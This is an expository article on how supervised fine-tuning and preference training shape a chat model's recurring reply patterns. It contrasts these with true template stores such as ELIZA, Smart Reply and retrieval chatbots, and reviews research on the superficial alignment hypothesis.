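# Whether fine-tuning on dialogue gives a language model template-like responses without a store of templates

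## How fine-tuning on dialogue turns a text predictor into a chat model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each piece of text that might come next. Developers first train it on a very large amount of writing, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably answer the user. Developers then train the base model on example conversations, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and usually train it further on people's preferences between replies. The result is a chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT and its competitors. Many of a chat model's replies open alike, go through the same steps in the same order and end with a similar offer. Developers did not give the model a list of these replies to pick from, and researchers disagree about what the training changes inside the model to make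 it answer this way.

A single prompt is enough to show the change. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) took saved versions of an open base model called CrystalCoder and fine-tuned each with a single pass over a tenth of a collection of dialogues. An appendix gives the output before and after fine-tuning for the prompt "You are stupid, I do not like you anymore!!!!" The base model produced a blurb for a new track by a New Zealand band, while the fine-tuned model replied "Thank you for the compliment!" and went on to say that it was happy to do a good job, was still learning, and took pride in thoughtful answers.

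The lightly fine-tuned model responds to the insult as if it were a compliment, but its output still has the form of a chat reply. It thanks the user, expresses pleasure and describes itself as a helpful assistant. In this one case, the model produced the form of a chat reply before it could produce a sensible one. CrystalChat, which was fully fine-tuned, answers what seems to be the same insult with "I'm sorry to hear that" and an offer to help. The light fine-tuning raised the last saved version's score on a multiple-choice reasoning test only from 47.3% to 49.4%.

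### Predicting the next token

When the base model produced the band blurb, it was doing what it was trained to do. A shouted line of text on the web could be a lyric or a song title, and a blurb could plausibly follow it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, gives two similar cases from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. Given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Given "Translate to French: The small dog", it continued the sentence in English, saying that the dog crossed the road.

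A language model predicts tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. In a later draft of the book, Jurafsky and Martin give a simplified example in which only four tokens can follow the phrase "So long and thanks for". The model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A real model assigns a probability to every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

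Training sets these probabilities by adjusting the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. At each position in the training text, the program looks up the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The negative logarithm of that probability is the loss. If the next token was "all", the loss is 0.82; if it was "that", the loss is 2.53. A model that had put all its probability on the right token would have a loss of zero. The program then uses a method called gradient descent, which works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss and moves the weight a little in that direction. At the next position, the program supplies the true text so far, whatever the model would have guessed, and repeats the procedure.

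A model trained only to predict text can already answer some questions, given the right cue. Web text contains many lists of questions with their answers. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a good model given a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by "A:", will therefore assign a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin". But a question can be followed by things other than an answer, so without fine-tuning the model may not give one.

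### One fine-tuning example, step by step

Supervised fine-tuning continues the base model's training on example conversations. Jurafsky and Martin describe these as simply more training data, with the same objective of predicting the next token. Fine-tuning usually takes several passes over some thousands of examples, at a small fraction of what the base model cost. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) claims that essentially nothing about the model changes, except that it becomes more likely to complete a question with an answer. This is a fair description of the behaviour, but it is too strong if taken literally, because the weights do change, and what that change consists of is in dispute.

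*SFT Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for a widely used training program, gives a minimal example of a training dialogue. A user asks what color the sky is, and the assistant answers "It is blue."

The program first turns this exchange into one continuous string. It puts a marker before the question to identify the user, another before the answer to identify the assistant, and further markers where a turn ends. These special tokens are the chat markup. Different developers use different markup, even with the same base model. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* compares two chat models built from Mistral-7B, one that uses a pair of markers around each user message and one that uses a label for each speaker. The guide emphasizes that a chat model is still continuing a sequence of tokens, with or without markup.

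The string then goes through the model, which gives a probability distribution at every position. Only the positions in the reply count towards the loss:

loss = − Σ log p(reply token | prompt, earlier reply tokens)

Suppose the model gives "It" a probability of 0.2 as the first token of the reply. Each later token has a probability given the tokens before it: 0.9 for "is", 0.5 for "blue", 0.8 for the full stop, and 0.9 for the marker that ends the turn. The product, about 0.065, is the probability of the whole reply, and the loss is its negative logarithm, about 2.74. Lowering the loss is therefore the same as making this exact reply more probable. The closing marker matters as much as the words because the model learns from it to stop after an answer, where a base model would run on.

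The training program then adjusts the weights. Just before the model converts its output into probabilities, it has a raw score for each token in the vocabulary. Training pushes up the score of the token in the example in proportion to one minus its probability, and pushes down every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. So "It", at 0.2, gets a strong push, and "is", at 0.9, a weak one; fine-tuning changes the scores most where the base model would have chosen a different token. The program can change the scores only by changing the weights that produce them, and those same weights produce the scores for every other prompt. A step that trains the model on the sky question therefore also slightly shifts the probabilities for questions about cooking.

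The model reads the user's words as context but usually isn't trained to produce them. *Command A* (2025), the report on a language model for businesses, says that prompt tokens are fed in but their loss is masked out. *Aegis* (2025), a work on tracing errors in systems of several AI agents, writes the mask into the loss formula as a factor that is 1 for reply tokens and 0 for the rest. Fine-tuning doesn't require this mask, and developers choose whether to use it. Hugging Face's trainer leaves the prompt out of the loss by default when the data come as pairs of prompt and completion, but a developer who supplies whole conversations has to turn on a setting to restrict the loss to the assistant's turns.

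The loss has no term for tone, politeness or the order of a reply's parts. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) describes fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA3 to soothe worried patients, using the same sum over reply tokens that would be used to train a model to write code. The soothing tone therefore has to come from the example replies and from what the base model had already learned.

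*Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) reports that models gave conversational responses more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on only 100 samples, provided the training settings were suitable. The full dataset had 9,000 question-and-answer pairs. Prompting the same models for a natural, conversational tone, without fine-tuning, was much less effective. Two of the models, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1-mini, were already chat models, so the result is better evidence of how little data it takes to change a model's tone than of how little it takes to turn a base model into a chat model.

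### How the model generates a reply

When someone uses the finished model, the software wraps their message in the same chat markup and adds the tokens that open the assistant's turn. Hugging Face warns that without those tokens, the model may continue the user's message. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. In the textbook example, once "all" has been added, "the" becomes the most probable next token at 0.77. The loop ends when the software picks the end-of-turn marker or reaches a length limit.

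The software can pick in more than one way. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. It is deterministic, so the same model with the same context will give the same string each time, and Jurafsky and Martin note that the text tends to be generic and repetitive. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Plain sampling has the opposite fault: each odd token is improbable, but there are so many of them that one gets through often enough to spoil a sentence. The usual compromise is to sample after adjusting a setting called temperature, written τ, which divides the scores u before softmax:

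p(token i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the scores, and probability piles up on the leading token. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. With the four candidates from before, the effect is large:

| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
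| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The weights are identical in all four rows. A chat model that gives the same reply to the same prompt, word for word, may be running at a low temperature, so the repetition alone isn't evidence that anyone stored the reply. A high temperature can also hide a strong preference in the weights.

The software never consults the fine-tuning examples during this loop. Jurafsky and Martin distinguish training, which sets the weights, from inference, which uses them to generate text, and the only inputs to inference are the weights and the text so far. A developer could delete the file of example conversations after training and the model would reply exactly as before. This leaves open how much of the examples' wording someone could recover from the weights, which depends on how training changed the weights.

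### Preference training, LoRA and embedding similarity

Most chat models go through preference training after supervised fine-tuning. People, or a model standing in for them, compare two replies to the same prompt. Training then makes the chosen reply more probable and the rejected one less so, either by reinforcement learning or by a direct method such as DPO (direct preference optimization). In one of Jurafsky and Martin's example pairs, about garlic as a remedy for colds, the chosen reply says it can help but "may make you stink". Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the reinforcement-learning version to ideas from economics, philosophy and optimal control. A habit in a finished chat model may therefore come from either supervised fine-tuning or preference training.

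Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices, A and B, whose product is added to a large weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 64 (the rank is the narrow dimension of A and B), LoRA trains 524,288 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

Embedding similarity measures how close two replies are in meaning. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The researchers in the tone-of-voice experiments used a semantic similarity score to check that their fine-tuned models still gave answers close to the expected ones. Two replies can score high without sharing a phrase, so embedding similarity can't establish that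 a model is repeating its wording.

### Three things called a "template"

The word "template" causes much confusion in this subject because people use it for largely unrelated things.

In software documentation, a "chat template" specifies which markers go before the user's message, before the assistant's message, and at the end. The chat template in a chat model's files contains this markup and no replies.

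A template can also be a stored reply, or a reply with blanks to fill, that a program looks up. Rule-based chatbots such as ELIZA, from the 1960s, used templates of this kind. A template store is an explicit, listable set of such replies, separate from the program that picks among them.

When users complain that a chatbot's answers are templated, they generally mean that the answers resemble each other. A response pattern is a regularity that many replies share in their wording, grammar or order, such as "I'm sorry to hear that" followed by an offer of help. The term describes only the outputs, so a chatbot can show a response pattern with or without a store of templates, just as a person can open every letter with the same sentence without owning a book of form letters.

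Supervised fine-tuning, as described above, uses chat markup and produces response patterns, but none of its steps builds a store of templates. The model computes every reply afresh, token by token, which leaves open what fine-tuning changes in the weights to make those replies look alike.

Researchers have given three partly overlapping explanations of what fine-tuning on dialogue does. The first is that the base model could already write in many styles, including that of a helpful assistant, and fine-tuning selects that one. The second is that fine-tuning concentrates probability on the replies that were common in the training data, so the alternatives become rare. The third is that the weights hold the training replies themselves, in a form that lets the model reproduce at least some of them.

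## What a store of reply templates is, and how to test for one

CrystalChat replied to an insult with "I'm sorry to hear that". The rule-based chatbot ELIZA could reply "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED". In ELIZA's case, the line behind the reply is easy to find, because Weizenbaum (1966) printed the program's whole stock of replies in an appendix of about two pages.

### ELIZA's script

Weizenbaum called this stock the script. It consists of keywords, each with its own rules. A decomposition rule is a pattern that splits a sentence into numbered parts, and a reassembly rule is a reply with a blank for one or more of those parts. Weizenbaum follows the sentence "You are very helpful" through the program:

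1. The program looks up each word in its dictionary of keywords. It finds "you", which has an instruction to swap it for "I", so the working text becomes "I are very helpful".
2. It tries the decomposition rules for "you" in order. The rule (0 I REMIND YOU OF 0) doesn't fit. The rule (0 I ARE 0) does, because 0 stands for any number of words, including none. It splits the text into nothing, "I", "are" and "very helpful".
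3. It takes the first reassembly rule listed under that pattern, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM 4), and puts the fourth part in the blank.
4. It prints "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM VERY HELPFUL".

The program also records which reassembly rule it has used, so the next sentence that fits the same pattern gets the next rule on the list. After the last rule, the program goes back to the first. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user mentions being depressed and gets the "sorry" line. The user then types "I am unhappy", and the program replies "DO YOU THINK COMING HERE WILL HELP YOU NOT TO BE UNHAPPY", the next entry on the same list. The pattern behind both replies covers only the words sad, unhappy, depressed and sick.

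If a sentence contains no keyword, the program usually prints an all-purpose line such as "PLEASE GO ON". It can also reuse something the user said earlier. When the user types only "Bullies.", the program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend mentioned at the start of the conversation. It had made this question from the earlier sentence and saved it for input without a keyword.

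The script was separate from the program that read it. There were scripts in English, Welsh and German, and a user could type EDIT in the middle of a conversation, change some lines and continue with the new version.

### Neural networks that choose from a list

A program can also use a neural network to pick from a store. Google's Smart Reply, which suggested three short answers to an email, worked like this. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), in *Smart Reply*, describe training an LSTM, an older type of network for processing text, on emails and the replies people sent. The training objective is the same as in supervised fine-tuning, and the network computes the probability of a whole reply in the same way. The difference lies in how the system then chooses a reply:

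r* = argmax P(r | o), taken over every r in R

Here o is the incoming message, and R is a fixed set of approved replies.

The network could write replies without the fixed set R. Given an email from someone free on Tuesday and Wednesday, it generated "I can do Tuesday.", "I can do Wednesday.", "I can do Tuesday!" and several similar replies. Kannan and colleagues added R because some probable replies were unfit to show to users, among them "your the best!", "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone".

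To build the set, they began with a few million sentences that occurred often in anonymised email. They sorted these by intent, starting from about 100 groups with a few examples each, and human raters checked the results. When an email arrives, the network still builds replies one token at a time, but the program discards any partial reply that isn't the beginning of an entry in R. For "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" the final suggestions are "Sure, I'll be there.", "Yes, I can." and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow." The program includes the refusal because it searches for one when the top suggestions are all positive.

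A separate network first estimates whether the user is likely to send a short reply. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) explains that the user sees no suggestions if the network's score is below a threshold. The original system made suggestions for about 11% of messages. It produced 12,900 different suggestions a day across all users, so a store can be large enough that no single user would notice its limits.

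The same approach can run a whole conversation. *Deploying a Retrieval based Response Model for Task Oriented Dialogues* (Poddar, Szarvas and colleagues, 2022) describes a customer-service chatbot at Amazon. The chatbot is retrieval-based, meaning that it ranks replies from a ready-made pool, whereas a generative system writes them. To build the pool, the team went through human agents' sentences from anonymised customer chats, starting with the most frequent, and kept those that differed enough from the ones they already had. They found that 500 to 1,000 sentences could cover this kind of conversation well.

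Some sentences in the pool come with actions and conditions. When the software replies "I have issued a refund to your credit card", it also issues the refund. It removes that sentence from the candidates if the order isn't eligible for a refund. A ranking network scores the candidates based on the conversation and the order details, and picks a reply. Poddar and colleagues preferred this to a generative model because they thought it nearly impossible to guarantee the style, quality and privacy of freely generated text.

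The pool also limits what the chatbot can do. Human agents who could use only sentences from the pool resolved 56.6% of cases in which customers wanted to start a return. The chatbot by itself later resolved 55.3%, so a better ranking network would have raised that rate only slightly without new sentences in the pool.

### Five marks of a store

ELIZA has hand-written rules and the other two systems have neural networks, but all three share five features.

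| Mark of a store | ELIZA | Smart Reply | Amazon's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can list the entries | The script | The set R | The pool of sentences |
| The program matches each input to an entry | By keyword and pattern | By probability, within R | By the ranking network's score |
| The reply is the entry, with any blanks filled | Blanks take the user's words | A complete short reply | A complete sentence |
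| Editing an entry changes only the replies that use it | Edit the script | Edit R and keep the network | Edit the pool and keep the network |
| An input with no match gets a fallback | "PLEASE GO ON" | No suggestions | Transfer to a human agent |

The table omits repetition because it is a poor test for a store. ELIZA and the system built by Poddar and colleagues both have a store, yet they vary their replies. ELIZA rotates its lines to avoid repeating itself. Poddar and colleagues found that their system favored common sentences such as "No worries, let me see what I can do to help you out" over rarer ones such as "No worries, I will check that for you real quick." When they made the selection partly random, the rarer sentences came up more often. Smart Reply's network, by contrast, produced a series of near-identical sentences about Tuesday when it was composing freely. This was partly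 due to the search method, which looks for the most probable strings, and these tend to be close variants of each other. Even so, the sentences show that a network can produce a strong response pattern with no list to choose from.

### The marks applied to a chat model's weights

A chat model has the equivalent of Smart Reply's P(r | o) without the set R. Its files contain the weights, a vocabulary of tokens and the chat markup, and none of these is a list of replies. Nobody could make such a list by collecting everything the model might output, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so plain sampling could in principle produce any string. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of twenty tokens. Researchers have recovered some training replies from models' weights, but by prompting the models and checking the output against known text.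 A chat model therefore clearly fails the test of listing.

A chat model also has no fallback of the kind in the table. ELIZA prints "PLEASE GO ON" when it finds no keyword, but a chat model does no such search. The probabilities for the next token always add up to one, so the software always has a token to pick, even when the model has no sensible answer. The lightly fine-tuned version of CrystalCoder, for example, answered an insult by thanking the user for the compliment. A chat model may answer an unfamiliar question by saying that it doesn't know, but it computes that reply like any other.

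The loop that generates a reply does not compare the user's message with stored entries, so the software itself does no matching. The network might still have learned to do something equivalent internally, and only experiments can settle that. One useful experiment would be to change a prompt little by little and watch the reply. In a system with a store, the reply stays the same or jumps to a different entry. For example, Weizenbaum's pattern (0 YOU 1 ME) requires exactly one word between "you" and "me". It fits "It seems that you hate me" but not "It seems you hate and love me", so the program uses another rule for the second sentence. If a chat model's reply changes by a word or a clause as the prompt changes, that is evidence against matching to whole replies, although the model could still be matching to shorter phrases.

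Comparing a chat model's replies with those in its fine-tuning data gives some evidence of whether the model fills in the blanks in stored entries. If the replies match word for word except for a name or a topic, the model is at least behaving as if it had a frame with a blank. This wouldn't establish that it has a store, because a model that had only come to favour certain words very strongly would produce the same text.

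Editing is a better test. If a reply template had its own place in the weights, someone could change it without affecting other replies. Ordinary training doesn't work like this, since the same weights contribute to every reply. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an example. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI traced much of this to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the reward tended to favour replies that mentioned such creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but during training the mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it.

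More targeted edits to the weights can do better. The models of the Chinese company DeepSeek are a good test because some of their replies look a lot like stored text. *R1dacted* (2025) reports an experiment with 10,030 prompts that tend to trigger censorship in the company's R1 model. A related model, DeepSeek-V3, answered 12.92% of them with a "template-like response" that was positive about China and failed to answer the question. It refused another 0.48% outright. R1 gave the same two kinds of reply much more often.

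R1's weights are public, and according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), one group identified the parameters most closely associated with censorship and removed them. The group reported that the resulting model answered politically sensitive questions without refusing and kept most of its benchmark performance. This is evidence that a response pattern can be localised in the weights to some degree. The edit was still much coarser than a change to ELIZA's script, which can replace a single sentence, because it removed a way of responding to a whole range of questions. The editing test therefore gives a mixed result, since ordinary training fails it but targeted edits come closer to passing than one might expect.

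### Stored messages around the model

A chat product such as ChatGPT contains software outside the model that can check the user's message or the model's reply and show a fixed notice instead of an answer. These notices are literally a store of templates, so a product can have a store even if its model has none.

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not output the name "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that including the name anywhere in a prompt ended the chat immediately, as did the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name?*, a New York Times story carried by the Deccan Herald that December, described a theatre professor in Manchester named David Mayer, whose travel and finances were disrupted for years because a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had once used his name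 as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether the block was connected to the professor, but said that a tool had mistakenly flagged the name for privacy protection.

The details fit a rule outside the model. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted that the problem affected only the ChatGPT apps. Developers using OpenAI's programming interface could still get the name from its models, which would be hard to explain if training had made the models unable to produce it. The repair was also very narrow, as it would be if someone had edited one entry in a list. Within days ChatGPT could write "David Mayer", while Turley, Zittrain and at least two other names still caused an error.

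ChatGPT could not explain why it had been unable to say the name. When asked, it replied "I'm not sure what happened there!" and added that it could normally mention any name that wasn't tied to something harmful or private, according to the Deccan Herald. A language model can describe a filter only if its training data or prompt contains something about the filter, so asking a chatbot whether it uses templates is a poor way to find out.

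The goblins took far longer to remove. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, dropped the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered out training data that mentioned them. But GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it still had the habit when it came out. For its coding tool, Codex, the company resorted to adding an instruction to the text that the model reads before the user's message. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported that this was an instruction not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant, and that it appeared twice. An instruction like this resembles an entry in a store in that anyone can read or delete it. But it works by changing the probabilities the model computes, so the model can still produce the word, whereas the filter on "David Mayer" stopped the reply whatever the model computed.

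Newer products have more elaborate rules of this kind. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, from Anthropic, explains that separate classifiers, which are models trained to recognise a category of text, monitor Claude Sonnet 4.5's inputs and outputs. They block requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and sometimes block harmless requests by mistake. In 2026, Anthropic let users of Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 choose whether the product responds to a flagged message by pausing the conversation or by switching automatically to another model. After a switch, the user still gets an ordinary reply, but a different set of weights computes it, so a sudden change in a chatbot's manner may come from a change of model.

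A pattern in a product's replies can come from the model's weights or from an external filter. *Six misconceptions about large language models* points out that with closed models, it is hard for outsiders to tell which is responsible. With an open model such as R1, researchers can run the weights on their own computers, without the company's filters, and see whether the pattern is still there.

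## The view that fine-tuning selects a style the model already has

A base model's training text includes forum answers, how-to guides, interviews and advertising copy, and the model can continue any of them in the same style. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that fine-tuning makes one of these styles, that of a helpful assistant, the default. They proposed that a model gets almost all of its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, the initial training on general text. The later training, which they call alignment, then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

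The idea is easier to see as a sum over styles:

p(reply | prompt) = Σₛ p(style s | prompt) × p(reply | prompt, style s)

Suppose that after an insult, a base model assigns 2% of its probability to replies in the style of a polite assistant, and the rest to lyrics, quarrels and blurbs. Fine-tuning that only selected a style would raise the 2% to nearly 100% without changing how likely each reply is within that style. This division into styles only describes the model's output, and the weights contain no list of styles.

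If the hypothesis is right, a base model should behave much like a chat model once its prompt makes the style clear, and fine-tuning should need few examples.

### Gopher's dialogue prompt

Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind had tried the prompt before the hypothesis had a name. In *Scaling Language Models*, they gave their base model, Gopher, only the question "What am I thinking?" It produced a story about lying awake at 12:37 on a Friday night, a blog-like post about films to see after the Golden Globes, and a string of further questions. They then put a text before the user's message that described Gopher as a respectful, polite conversation partner and began a conversation with a fictional user. When asked about cell biology after this prompt, Gopher, with its weights unchanged, replied "Sure, I can tell you some basic facts" and gave a few sentences about the nucleus and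 DNA.

The team also fine-tuned Gopher on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue and asked people whether they preferred this version's responses or the original's. Over 1,400 ratings, people preferred the fine-tuned version 50% of the time, which surprised the researchers. But both versions had the dialogue prompt, so the test measured only what fine-tuning added to a prompt that already worked. The dialogues also came from the same collection of web pages as part of Gopher's pretraining data, so training on them may have added little.

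The prompt gave Gopher a conversational style but did not make it reliable. When asked for the value of e^(iπ) + 1, which is 0, it answered "Yes it's 2" and then denied any uncertainty about its answers. Rae and colleagues stressed that the prompted model was "still just a language model".

### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues tested how few examples fine-tuning needs. They fine-tuned a version of Meta's LLaMa with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts paired with replies, with no preference training. They wrote 200 of the examples themselves and took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for fiction and 50 from a research collection of language tasks.

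LIMA's training data paired varied prompts with replies that were deliberately made alike. The dataset excluded Stack Exchange answers that used "I" or "my", and replaced the usual wikiHow opening, "This article", with "The following answer". Many of the replies written for the dataset acknowledged the question before answering it, because early experiments suggested that a consistent format improved the model.

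Crowd workers compared LIMA's replies to 300 new prompts with those of other models, and judged LIMA's equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003. LIMA also did better than a LLaMa model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. LIMA could hold a conversation of several turns even though none of its 1,000 training examples was one, and adding 30 such conversations to the training data made it much better at this.

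This is good evidence that a small dataset can produce a capable chat model, but weaker evidence about what the model learned from the data. Preference ratings reflect both style and substance, and they would not reveal copied wording. The researchers chose a version of LIMA that had been trained on each of the 1,000 examples between five and ten times, which may have been enough for the weights to retain some of the replies.

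### Which tokens the training changes

A more direct test is to compare the probabilities of a chat model with those of its base model. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, did this in three steps:

1. They gave the chat model a question and recorded its reply, using greedy decoding.
2. At each position in the reply, they gave the base model the same question and the chat model's reply up to that point.
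3. They ranked the base model's candidates for the next token and looked up the rank of the token that the chat model had chosen.

For Llama-2-7b and its chat version, Lin and colleagues report these shares:

| Type of position | Rank of the chat model's token in the base model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 1 | 77.7% |
| Marginal | 2 or 3 | 14.5% |
| Shifted | 4 or lower | 7.8% |

In a reply about the smallest breed of dog, "Chihuahua" and the facts about its size were mostly at unshifted positions. The tokens that often shifted included "Thank", "Hello", "Great", "However", "apolog", the marker that ends the reply, and "Rem", the beginning of "Remember", which introduces a reminder at the end of many replies. These are largely the words that make chat replies look alike. Shifted tokens were similarly rare in two other pairs of models, whose chat versions had supervised fine-tuning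 but no preference training.

The chat model and the base model differed most at the beginning of a reply. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's chosen token ranked better than fifth on average among the base model's predictions. A base model given the question and the words "Thank you for asking! The" would answer the question fluently.

The shares make the two models look more alike than they are. At every position, the base model has the chat model's own words as context, including the greeting and the first items of any list, so it never has to produce the style on its own. Some of the agreement is also unrelated to chat. For example, almost any language model will rank "for" highly after "Thank you".

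A small share of tokens can also make a large difference. In a reply of 300 tokens, 7.8% is about 23 tokens, and one near the beginning can determine whether the model answers or refuses. Qwen Pilot's *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, shows this for reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The trained model behaved almost identically to its base model at most positions. But when the team inserted a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's output, the base model's performance rose to match the trained model's. Replacing a few of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices removed the gains. The experiment shows that a model can learn something important while changing few tokens, though it didn't test dialogue.

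### A prompt with three examples

Lin and colleagues then asked how well a base model could do without fine-tuning. Their method, URIAL, puts 1,011 tokens before the user's question, containing a description of a helpful, honest assistant followed by three questions with sample answers. The answers have many habits people associate with chatbots. The one about renewable energy begins "Hello! Absolutely, below are some of the most common types", continues with a numbered list and ends by inviting more questions.

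OpenAI's models then scored the replies to 1,000 prompts on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and engagement, using a scale of 1 to 5. With URIAL, the base model Mistral-7b averaged 4.63, while its developer's fine-tuned version averaged 4.44. Llama-2-70b scored 4.74 with URIAL, against 4.67 for its chat version. The smaller Llama-2-7b improved from 2.90 to 4.33 with URIAL, still below its chat version's 4.47.

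One comparison used an actual store of about 800,000 examples. For each question, software retrieved the most similar examples and put them in the prompt. Llama-2-7b scored 3.72 this way, well below the 4.33 it reached with URIAL, which used the same three examples every time. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since only URIAL included the description of the assistant, but a few demonstrations of the right style seem to have helped more than a large supply of relevant replies.

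URIAL is the best evidence in this early work that a response pattern doesn't require stored replies in the weights, because its base model hadn't been fine-tuned on replies. The prompt does contain three replies, but they are about stolen money, a police interview and renewable energy. The test questions ranged over medicine, finance, the humanities and everyday life, so the model had to compute whatever the three replies didn't supply. Lin and colleagues say that coding, mathematics and work as an agent may still need fine-tuning.

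### The objection that more data keeps helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that this evidence came mainly from chat, where style counts for a lot. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Performance P grew with the number of examples D as a power law:

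P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here b is a constant fitted to each curve. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. Each further example adds less than the one before, but the score never reaches a point where the model has fully adopted the style and stops improving.

They also fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8b on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked answers from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using the judging prompt from the LIMA experiments, it preferred the LIMA copy's replies 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24%. On the questions with several steps, GPT-4o's preferences agreed with accuracy. The maths result is a strong reason not to take high ratings from a judge, such as those for LIMA and URIAL, as proof of ability.

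The researchers then sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew. Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification". It may well oversimplify where abilities come from, but this experiment supports it fairly well as an account of response patterns, since the models learned the format almost at once. This fits the tone-of-voice experiments, although the format here, a chain of smaller questions and answers followed by a separator and the final answer, was narrower than a conversational style.

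Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether models could learn new facts, using 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended. Models already fine-tuned to reason in steps were better at learning and using these facts. This contradicts their summary of the hypothesis, which was that all knowledge comes from pretraining. Zhou and colleagues had written that it comes "almost entirely" from pretraining, which leaves room for some new facts.

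### Measuring adaptation by the length of a program

This dispute is partly about words, since nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces both with the length of a computer program.

They define a task T by its possible inputs, how probable each input is, and a rule S that scores any output. For maths problems, the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of a program P is its average over the inputs x:

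score(P) = E[S(x, P(x))]

The complexity of the task at performance level δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that level:

C(T, δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solved maths problems from scratch would need to handle English as well as arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. The conditional version lets the program use a model's weights, θ, without counting them towards its length:

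C(T, δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

The first quantity minus the second is the amount of information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex on their own but need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

No general method can compute the length of the shortest program. But any program that works sets an upper limit, so the researchers looked for short ones. Each consists of a Python script and a data file, and standard software libraries don't count towards the length. They built the programs in three ways:

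- **From a prompt.** The file holds a compressed prompt, which the program puts before each question.
- **From training data.** The file holds compressed examples, and the program fine-tunes the model on them before it answers anything.
- **From parameters.** The file holds the finished weights of a small add-on to the model, such as the matrices that LoRA trains.

The programs compress text using the model's probabilities, so a probable token takes very few bits. The reply "It is blue." from the earlier training example had a probability of about 0.065, so it would need about 4 bits (−log₂ 0.065), compared with 88 bits as plain text. A reply the base model was already likely to give therefore adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

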